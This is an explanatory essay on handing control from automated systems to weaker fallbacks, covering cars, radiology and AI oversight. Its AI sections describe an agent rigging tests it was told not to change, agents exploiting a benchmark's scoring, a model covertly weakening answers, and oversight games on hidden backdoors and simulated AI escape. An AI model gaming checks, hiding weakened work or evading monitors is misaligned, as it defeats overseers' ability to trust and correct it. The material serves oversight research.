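The Cruise crash offers some support for this. The car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but its object-tracking software did not recognise them. A crude check that compared wheel speeds finally stopped the car, without having to identify what was wrong. Koopman reports that without this check the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

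No set of sensors will detect every problem, so it also matters how much harm a backup does when its assumptions are false. On the wet road, braking in a straight line didn't prevent the crash, but it cut the impact speed from 90 km/h to 57. Unnecessary braking is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop. But a car that pulls over based on a false picture of its surroundings can injure someone it would not have touched if it were stationary. If two backups are equally safe under the proof's assumptions, the better choice is the one that does less harm when those assumptions are false.

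## Giving up competence for trust in the oversight of AI

Control engineers trust a simple backup because they can prove what it will do. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model, so its supervisors have to judge how far to trust it. They may prefer to give work to a weaker model or a person, even when the stronger model would do it better. Some researchers study systems built on that choice.

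### Inability and unwillingness

A model can fail because it is unable to do what someone asks, or because it is able to but does something else. The second kind of failure is usually called *unwillingness*, though the word describes behaviour and needn't imply that the model wants anything. Suppose a developer tells an agent to repair a program without changing its tests, and the agent makes the tests easier to pass. This is unwillingness if the agent understood the instruction, and inability if it misread it.

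The developer gets the same faulty program whether the model misreads an instruction or disobeys it, but the remedies differ. A more capable model is less likely to misread the instruction, but it is not necessarily more likely to obey it, and its shortcuts may be harder to spot. A model's low confidence is a reasonable trigger for handing control to a fallback when the worry is that the model can't do the task, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will follow instructions.

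Sometimes the user is the one who shouldn't be trusted. A model that does exactly what a malicious user wants is both able and willing, and its competence makes the harm worse.

### How much distrust justifies a handover

The deferral rule given earlier assumes that both parties are trying to do the task. To allow for distrust, let *p* now be the chance that the primary controller acts harmfully on a case, rather than the chance that it is right, and let *H* be the resulting harm. Handing over causes two losses. *V* is the value lost because the fallback does a slower or plainer job even when it makes no mistakes. *E* is the extra loss from the fallback's errors, equal to the difference between the two parties' rates of honest error multiplied by the loss from an error.

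1. If the primary controller keeps the case, the expected loss is *pH* plus the cost of its honest errors.
2. If the fallback takes the case, the expected loss is *V* plus the cost of the fallback's honest errors.
3. Subtracting the cost of the primary controller's honest errors from both amounts leaves *pH* on one side and *V* + *E* on the other.

> hand over if *pH* > *V* + *E*

The right-hand side is the competence gap, expressed in units of harm. Dividing it by *H* gives the threshold for *p*.

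Suppose *H* is 100, *V* is 0.3, and the fallback makes no more honest errors than the primary controller. The threshold is then 0.3 ÷ 100, or 0.3%, so a small suspicion is enough to justify handing over. If the fallback is instead 5 percentage points more likely to make an error that loses 100, the expected loss from handing over rises by 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the threshold rises to 5.3%. An overseer who forgot about those errors would hand over at *p* = 1%, expecting to lose 0.3 to avoid a loss of 1, but the expected loss from handing over would be 5.3.

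Hard cases may give a model more opportunity to do unnoticed harm, but a weak fallback is also likely to make more mistakes on them. Suppose *p* is 1% on an easy case and 3% on a hard one, and the fallback makes extra errors only on the hard one. The overseer can also abandon the task, at a net loss of 2. The table shows the expected losses, compared with a primary controller that never acts harmfully.

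| | Primary controller continues | Fallback takes over | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Hard case | 3 | 5.3 | 2 |

The overseer has three times as much reason to distrust the primary controller in the hard case, but handing control to the fallback has gone from the best choice to the worst. Stopping is now the best choice, if the task can be stopped with little loss.

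The rule assumes that the fallback never does deliberate harm. If it might, its chance of doing so must be subtracted from *p*. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. It would take about 1,000 comparable cases without any harm to show, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 0.3%, and hard cases are often too rare or too varied to supply that many.

It may be easier to reduce *H*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding agents, suggests checkpoints that let a developer undo an agent's actions as well as its code changes. If these checkpoints cut the harm from 100 to 10, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.3% to 3%. The study also suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. That amounts to applying the rule with a rough estimate of *H* and no estimate of *p*.

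### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

A weak overseer could train the stronger model to do the task properly rather than take over from it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this works. They wanted an analogy for people supervising models much more capable than themselves.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. Their main measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

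> performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2, a much older model. Rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several replies people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

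If the teacher took over the task, users would get the teacher's score, so a takeover would recover none of the gap. Where training works, this is a good argument for using a weak overseer as a teacher instead of a fallback. But these students did not resist training, and they already had much of the ability, so the labels only had to bring it out. A student that could do the task but behaved well only during training would pose a different problem.

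The student models did not resist training, but they still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was far weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors were for these students.

Later results are better, but only on small models. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. A team of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude then raised this to 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. According to The Decoder, the improvement disappeared in production. The agents also sometimes exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected, according to Anthropic's technical account, so a high score needs checking too.

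### Can a weaker model tell when something is wrong?

A trigger based on distrust works only if someone notices misbehaviour. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision gets harder as the difference in ability grows.

They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat the oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

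> overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

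| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is the best, but it is unimpressive because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

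The trends are more encouraging than the table. In every game but Backdoor Code, overseers improved more with general ability than their opponents did. The outcome therefore depends on the kind of oversight as well as the difference in ability, and developers might be able to choose kinds that favour the overseer. However, the games were simple, and the opponents were models told to misbehave, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a model would misbehave unprompted.

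None of the overseers had to do the stronger model's work. A judge can recognise the better argument without being able to write it, and a model that finds malicious code may be unable to write the program correctly. The results therefore concern the trigger for handing over control, and do not measure how well the overseer would do as a fallback.

A weak trigger limits what even an excellent fallback can achieve. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 3% of cases and its overseer catches one harmful action in ten. Of the cases the overseer lets through, about 2.7% are still harmful.

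Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of their games could eventually yield an estimate of the chance that powerful AI escapes human control. The public estimates they cite vary widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts it at 10–20%, and Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought losing control was the default outcome. This chance is different from *p*, the chance of harm on a single request, but the disagreement suggests that people are far from agreeing on a value for *p*.

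### People who review an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested human overseers on short programming tasks. Each of 36 participants had an AI agent write six Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that the required automatic checks caught, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

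In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got.

| Step | Cases |
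|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two with less targeted methods. Almost everyone checked something, so the failures came mainly from checking the wrong thing or misreading the result. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an overseer's confidence would be a poor guide to when to call in someone else.

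Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants fixed half of the defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a run of good work quickly makes people less careful.

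The last step in the table comes closest to a takeover. Once participants had recognised a defect, they fixed it in 26 of 30 cases. But the agent was still available, the functions were short, and those who got that far were probably among the better programmers. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done if the agent had stopped and left them to write the function.

Better displays may not solve the problem of noticing an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could take control of the browser at any time, yet 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with the wrong result. In one, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held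 only two.

The third study tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error, and the right to take over does little good if the person sees no reason to use it.

People who take over from an AI agent may have no record of its actions. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record, someone who inherits a half-finished task first has the extra work of finding out what the agent did before deciding what to do next.

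Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the human fallback to get worse over time. They argue that long use of AI weakens the critical judgement and specialist knowledge an overseer needs, and that people who approve one request after another stop reading them. They also describe a feedback loop in which companies train models on careless approvals. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents, and most of the direct evidence is still early. The results from colonoscopy are mixed, so the loss of skill is not certain.

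*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of what researchers know about human oversight comes from artificial checking exercises. Studies of takeovers are beginning to appear. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines measures of how often people take control from an agent and give it back. These measures record who was in control, but measuring a competence gap also requires knowing whether the person or the agent would have done better.

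### When labs send requests to a weaker model

Anthropic already passes some requests from a stronger model to a weaker one, mainly because it can't be sure what the user intends. Its model Claude Fable 5 could substantially help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so small AI systems called classifiers check every request and any files and search results the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that flagged requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back.

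The fallback here is deliberately weaker, although in most handovers a weak fallback is a drawback. Opus 5 cannot help an attacker as much as Fable 5 can, so *H* is the additional harm that Fable 5 would make possible. An honest biologist also gets less help from Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. The rule supports that policy if the harm is large enough. For example, with a value loss of 0.3 and a harm of one million, handing over is worthwhile if more than about one request in 3.3 million would lead to the harm.

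In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let through more harmless questions, such as those about lab results and symptoms. In its tests, this cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and tells people doing security work to expect frequent switches.

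The fallback affects some users far more than others. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* repeats the company's figure that the safeguards act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But it also quotes a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling who reported a switch at the start of practically every session, including one in which the only message was "hello!". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran the ProgramBench benchmark, the share of requests passed to the weaker model reached 100%, so the test did not measure Fable 5 at all.

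These figures count handovers but don't measure how much worse the weaker model's answers were. On many simple questions, its answers may have been hardly any worse.

The fallback model depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers the biology questions that the newer Opus 5.5 hands over, but passes some of the cybersecurity requests it receives to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gives approved organisations fewer restrictions through verification programmes. Verification lowers *p* in the rule, because a known laboratory is less likely to misuse the answer than an anonymous user.

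One of Fable 5's restrictions was briefly hidden. If a user asked for certain help with developing advanced AI, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer without saying so, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it apologised and made these requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). The visible switch seems clearly better for honest users, who can check the answer more carefully or ask elsewhere. If the switch were hidden, they would rely on weak work as if it came from the strong model, making the fallback's errors more harmful.

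OpenAI has handled suspicious requests to its coding tool, Codex, in several ways. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes Codex rerouting them to the less capable GPT-5.2. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that Codex holds a flagged request for an extra check and may offer the user a retry with a faster, weaker model called Luna. The user chooses whether to wait or retry, so legitimate work is either delayed or gets a poorer answer. After many flagged requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends, whatever the subject.

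On its service for software developers, OpenAI can instead stop safely by returning an error or suspending access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that this may occasionally catch legitimate security work. The company had already begun giving verified defenders easier access through a programme described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

### Microsoft's draft code

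In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control ahead of completing tasks. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

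Suppose an agent has to publish a report by noon but lacks permission to open one of the files, and it finds a password that would let it in. Under the draft, it should miss the deadline. The company gives up the value of one report but doesn't have to judge whether each workaround is harmless. That is a sensible trade when *V* is small and nobody can estimate *p*. It is harder to defend when failing the task is itself dangerous, as when the agent is restoring a hospital's computer system.

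Accepting shutdown matters even more, because every calculation in this section assumes that a handover happens when the overseer orders it. But a written rule is not evidence of how a model will behave. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and was still asking for comments. Training might make a model follow the code reliably, or only in situations similar to those in its training.

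Someone also has to deal with the task the model gave up. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises pausing risky changes for human approval and blocking them if no reviewer is available. If the agent has already moved half of a company's records to a new database, blocking the next step leaves the records split between two systems. The person who has to finish or reverse the move didn't do the earlier work and may not understand it.

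## How to measure the quality of a fallback

A company that relies on a person as the fallback for finishing a half-completed database move should know beforehand how well that person will do it. To find out, it has to compare the fallback's work on the deferred cases, under real conditions, with what would have happened without the handover.

The alternative to using a fallback is usually to let the primary controller continue. Sometimes it can't, as when the autopilot of Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings, and the evaluator must then compare the fallback with a safe stop or a different fallback. If several alternatives are possible, the evaluator should score them all, because a fallback can do better than the primary controller and still do worse than stopping.

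### Figures that are easier to get

A fallback's average accuracy is easy to measure, but in the 1,000-case example the wrong fallback scored higher. The accuracy of the whole system is more useful because it includes the effect of handing over control, though averaging over all cases makes that effect look smaller.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) analyses deferral to a person the way a medical trial analyses a drug. It estimates how much more often the person is right on the deferred cases than the model would have been, which is the competence gap with its sign reversed. On a set of everyday photographs, people were right 26.5 percentage points more often than the model on the 10% of pictures that the system deferred. Because the model still handled the other 90%, the whole system's accuracy rose by only about 2.7 points.

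People did worse than the model on photographs of galaxies whenever the system deferred more than 30% of the pictures. They seemed to do better when it deferred only 10% or 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The number of handovers can be a misleading measure of a fallback's quality. Suppose a fleet of cars calls its remote agents 1,000 times a month, and the agents make mistakes on 20 of the calls. Engineers then enable the cars to handle the 800 easiest calls themselves, which had accounted for 4 of the mistakes. The agents now get 200 calls and make 16 mistakes. Handovers have fallen by 80%, but the agents' mistakes have fallen by only 20%. Their error rate has risen from 2% to 8% because the remaining calls are harder, even though the agents are as competent as before. These figures also leave out any mistakes the cars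 make in the 800 situations they now handle themselves.

Reaction time doesn't measure anything that happens after the driver first moves the wheel or pedal. Tests that people expect, like the stall training of the Air France 447 co-pilots, remove part of the difficulty of taking over.

### Running the primary controller silently

The most direct way to see how the primary controller would have done on a deferred case is to keep it running after the handover and record its output without using it.

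Suppose a clinic's software defers 200 X-rays to a radiologist but records its own answer to each. The software and the radiologist are both right on 120 and both wrong on 16. Only the radiologist is right on 40, and only the software is right on 24. The software would have scored 72% and the radiologist scored 80%, so the competence gap is −8 points. The gap comes entirely from the 64 X-rays that only one of them got right.

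The same records can show which patients benefit from deferral. In a study of chest X-rays by Palomba and colleagues, the system deferred a fifth of the images, and people beat the model on those by 20.9 points. The advantage was 26.2 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. The researchers conclude that deferring helped men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, since a small sample can hide a real benefit, but the result is a good reason to calculate the advantage separately for each group.

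Running the model silently isn't always possible. Palomba and colleagues point out that using the model may be expensive or have side effects, and that its owner may not want to show an outside auditor predictions the system never acted on. It is harder still to get people's answers on cases the model handled. If a hospital gives some of its doctors' work to a model, it won't have the doctors' answers on those cases unless someone pays for them.

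In a car, a silent controller is informative only briefly after the handover, because the driver's actions soon change the situation. If the driver brakes, then two seconds later the software is planning for a slower car in a place it might never have reached. An evaluator therefore has to recreate the recorded scene in simulation and let the software keep driving to see what would have happened.

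The result of a simulation depends on how the simulated road users behave. If a real cyclist swerved because the driver braked, someone has to guess what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going. The recording may also contain the mistake that made the handover necessary. For example, a simulation based only on the Cruise car's object tracking would probably have left out the person under the car.

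### Outcomes that nobody sees

Silent running shows what the other party would have decided, but not what would have happened as a result. Suppose a radiologist clears a woman whom the software would have recalled. She doesn't have the biopsy that would show who was right, so the clinic knows only that the two disagreed. This is an example of the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision taken determines which outcomes can be observed.

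A few missing outcomes can reverse the comparison. If 20 of the 200 X-rays had no confirmed diagnosis, and the software and radiologist disagreed on all 20, those cases could move the gap by 10 points in either direction, which is more than the radiologist's 8-point advantage.

The clinic can report the range of possible gaps or try to narrow it. Later diagnoses will supply some of the missing data, though they may take years. The clinic can also offer a follow-up test to a random sample of the people it cleared, if the test is safe enough.

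The same problem arises when the fallback is a human driver. If the driver takes over and brakes, and no crash follows, the driver may have prevented one or responded to a false alarm. Counting every such takeover as a success would exaggerate the fallback's value, but counting only crashes would ignore the ones it prevented.

### Random assignment and its limits

A stronger design is to leave a random sample of the deferred cases with the primary controller. The fallback takes the rest under real conditions, including a cold start. If the evaluator follows up both groups in the same way, the difference in outcomes estimates the competence gap, subject to chance variation.

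Randomly assigning cases to the primary controller or the fallback can be hard to justify, because the trigger fired when someone thought the primary controller might get those cases wrong. It would be indefensible to let a self-driving car that might make a mistake drive past a school bus for the sake of an experiment, and the children could not consent. Random assignment is easier to justify when experts don't know which party is better and a second check can catch mistakes before they do harm. Breast screening can come close to this, because another radiologist can read every image before the clinic sends out a result.

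Palomba and colleagues think randomizing the decision to defer is impractical for these systems. This seems too pessimistic for low-stakes work. Someone sorting wildlife photographs could let the software handle a few per cent of those it would normally defer, with almost no harm.

When it's too dangerous to randomise whether to hand over control, a company may still be able to randomise how the handover is done. It could compare two alerts that it believes are equally safe, or send some requests to one agent and others to two agents. These experiments can show how much of the fallback's shortfall better design would remove, though they don't measure the competence gap.

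### Comparing cases on either side of the trigger

The trigger itself can provide a comparison without any randomisation. Suppose the clinic's software defers an X-ray when it estimates its own chance of error at 30% or more. An X-ray rated at 29.9% is much like one rated at 30.1%, but the software decides the first and a radiologist the second. This gives the gap at the threshold:

> competence gap at the threshold = primary controller's performance just short of it − fallback's performance just past it

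If the software is right on 71% of the X-rays that only just stay with it, and radiologists are right on 78% of those only just referred to them, the gap at the cut-off (software minus radiologists) is −7 points. Comparing cases just either side of a cut-off is called *regression discontinuity*, and researchers have used it since 1960 to study policies that apply only above some cut-off.

Palomba and colleagues used artificial data to compare a model with a simulated person on cases at the threshold for deferral. When the system kept only 20% of the cases, the person did 35.6 points worse than the model. When it kept 60%, the person did 48.5 points better. The system was most accurate when it kept 40% to 50%, where the two did about equally well at the threshold. A designer can use this comparison to adjust a trigger. The system should defer more cases if the fallback does better at the threshold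 and calls to it cost nothing, and fewer if the fallback does worse.

On real data, most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because too few cases lay near the threshold. A more basic weakness is that the method measures the gap only at the threshold, while Bainbridge's argument is most worrying for cases far beyond it, where the primary controller has serious difficulty.

The comparison also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If the clinic orders a second scan for every deferred patient, the radiologist will get credit for what the scan reveals. Palomba and colleagues note that data can disprove this assumption but can't confirm it. They also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the others. That may not hold where requests queue, so an evaluator there would do better to compare whole shifts or cities than single requests.

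Their human answers came from existing datasets, so the results, like replayed decisions, leave out the cold start, disuse and overload. On a live system, both the silent comparison and the comparison at the threshold would include all three.

### Scoring a driver's takeover

Serious crashes are too rare to be the only measure of how well drivers take over, so researchers also score the manoeuvre. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021), Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found no standard set of measures. Only seven of the 71 counted collisions. The review had excluded another 21 papers because they had no objective measure of quality.

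Researchers used ten different end points even for takeover time. The steering movement that counted as a takeover ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees, and the brake movement ranged from 0.036% to 10% of the pedal's travel. A driver resting a foot on the brake pedal might count as having taken over in one experiment but not in another.

*Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 30 metres from a wreck and approaching at 10 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds. Seventeen of the papers reported the lowest value during the takeover. The calculation assumes that both speeds stay constant, so a car 5 metres behind a lorry and moving at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it would crash if the lorry braked hard. A driver who stops abruptly in a motorway lane may also have a long time to collision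 with the wreck ahead but be hit by the car behind.

The European Commission tested time to collision and distance to the vehicle ahead on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, time to collision ranked the crash as more dangerous about 83% of the time, and distance to the vehicle ahead did so 88% of the time. Telling a good takeover from a mediocre one is probably harder than telling a crash from normal driving.

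*Peak lateral acceleration* measures how hard the driver swerved, and lower values count as better. But a hard swerve may be the right response to a late warning, and a driver who does nothing gets the best possible score until the impact.

*Stabilisation time* runs until the car is steady in its lane again. It can show when a driver reacts quickly but then wanders, though it depends on how the researcher defines steady. Many of the papers Cao and colleagues reviewed reported a related measure, how much the car's position in its lane varied.

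For *rated controllability*, trained observers watch a recording and judge how well the driver handled the situation. They can consider mistakes that a single number wouldn't reflect, such as a lane change without a shoulder check. But their standards may differ, and they may be too lenient when the driver avoided a crash by luck.

These measures describe only the driver. To calculate a competence gap from any of them, a researcher also needs the score that the automation or a safe stop would have achieved in the same scene.

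### What regulators check

Rules on partly automated cars deal mainly with whether the driver is ready to take over. UN Regulation 171 (available on EUR-Lex), which covers driver assistance, makes drivers responsible throughout and requires them to monitor the road and the system permanently. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council objects that the main safeguard checks where drivers are looking, which can't establish whether they are paying attention.

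UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which allow the driver to do other things. According to its introduction, reproduced by MarkLines, the car must be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond properly. As soon as it asks the driver to take over, it must also suspend anything on its own screens that is unrelated to driving.

The broader Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, was still a draft in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July. The regulation relies more on manufacturers' safety management, their documented case for safety and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore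 probably decide much of how to measure a takeover themselves.

The draft's conditions for treating a driver as "suitably engaged" include touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. The Autopilot crashes showed that touching the wheel is weak evidence of engagement.

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tighter conditions in September and October 2026. The driver would have to be in a position to work the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. If the driver was still not engaged when the available time ran out, the car would have to stop safely. Requiring a response is the most useful of these changes because it tests something the driver does, though much will depend on what counts as appropriate.

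China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in the Beijing Business Daily article *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety organisation and safety file, and an independent laboratory will run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Under the February draft, a car had to start reducing the risk by itself if its driver failed to respond (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

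The Chinese standard also requires the automation to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. This is a demanding benchmark for the automation, but it doesn't test the fallback, because a competent driver who has just looked up from a film may not become attentive in time.

### How many handovers are enough

Suppose a fallback has handled *n* calls without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

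> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a fallback completes *n* handovers without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 30 clean handovers, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean handovers, and below 0.1% about 3,000. If one handover fails, the 1% target takes about 470 handovers instead of 300.

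A fallback that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 handovers without a failure, so failing the test is weak evidence that the fallback is bad.

A driver whose car requests a takeover once a month would need 25 years to supply 300 handovers. Manufacturers have to combine data from many drivers, and the result describes an average driver. Testing ten people 30 times each would not solve this, because they would soon be well practised and ten people are too few to measure well how much drivers differ.

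The same arithmetic applies to the slowest drivers. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the slowest 1%, but a sample of 30 has only a 26% chance. A small experiment will therefore usually miss the drivers for whom the time budget is most dangerous. Reporting a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of drivers respond, also lets researchers include drivers who never respond, by counting them as slower than everyone else.

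Estimating a competence gap also takes many cases, but silent running reduces the number. In the X-ray example, a study that randomly assigned each case to the software or the radiologist would need about 890 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap. A study that used silent running to record both answers on every case would need about 390.

### Unannounced drills and load tests

A company that can't wait for 300 real emergencies can run drills. Waymo, for example, could occasionally send its agents a recorded scene of a school bus among their ordinary requests, without marking it as a test. The company would know the right answer, and a wrong one would endanger nobody. If the agents can't distinguish drills from real requests, the results will reflect how they perform from a cold start on an ordinary working day.

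The drills have to stay rare and varied, because staff who see a school bus every hour will be unusually alert to school buses and may learn to recognise the recordings. Drivers are harder to test. A surprise takeover request on a clear road shows whether the driver responds, but not how well the driver would deal with a wreck. Repeated false alarms might also teach drivers to ignore real requests. Tests with a serious hazard should be run in a simulator or on a closed track, and participants should not know when the hazard will appear.

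Single drills also miss overload. For a load test, a company could replay the requests from a past power cut to a team of agents at the usual rate, then at two, five and ten times that rate. It would record both the waiting time and the share of wrong answers at each step, because people who hurry may keep the queue short by answering badly. In the queue example, the team keeps up until demand has more than doubled, so a test at the normal rate would miss the problem.

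Regulators sometimes set a staffing ratio instead. Shanghai's rules for testing and demonstrating driverless cars require one remote safety officer per car by default and allow at most three cars per officer, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. A ratio is easy to check, but the protection it gives depends on how long each call takes and how many come in at once.

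### When the fallback changes

An estimate of a fallback's quality can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people whose accuracy in labelling everyday photographs fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

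The researchers built triggers that account for such changes. One version learns a separate rule for each point in a session. Another also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. On photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people, the second version made the whole system 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than an ordinary trigger. The gains were similar with those people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

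Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because time in the session already predicted most of the change. Feedback mattered more when an expert had an unexpected bad spell. These results came from simulations, and in a test on chest X-rays the researchers exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to compare. The gains in a hospital could therefore be smaller.

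If such a trigger stops sending cases to a tired expert, it receives no new evidence about that expert and can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether the expert has recovered. An unannounced drill would serve the same purpose without putting a real case at risk. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using the records only to decide when to defer.

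A measurement can also go out of date more slowly, as staff leave, skills fade, and software updates change which cases reach the fallback. An evaluator should repeat the measurement after any of these changes, but a fallback that gets ten calls a month needs two and a half years to reach 300. By then, different people doing a different job may have handled the early calls. Giving recent calls more weight keeps the estimate current but makes it less certain, so drills are most valuable for fallbacks that rarely get a call.

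| Measure | What it shows | How to get it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Competence on ordinary cases | Existing records | Ignores which cases reach the fallback |
| Number of handovers | How often the fallback gets a call | System logs | Can fall while the remaining calls get harder |
| Takeover time | Speed of the first response | Simulator or vehicle data | Ignores what follows, and its end point varies |
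| Time to collision, lateral acceleration | How close or harsh the manoeuvre was | Simulator or vehicle data | Can reward stopping in traffic or doing nothing |
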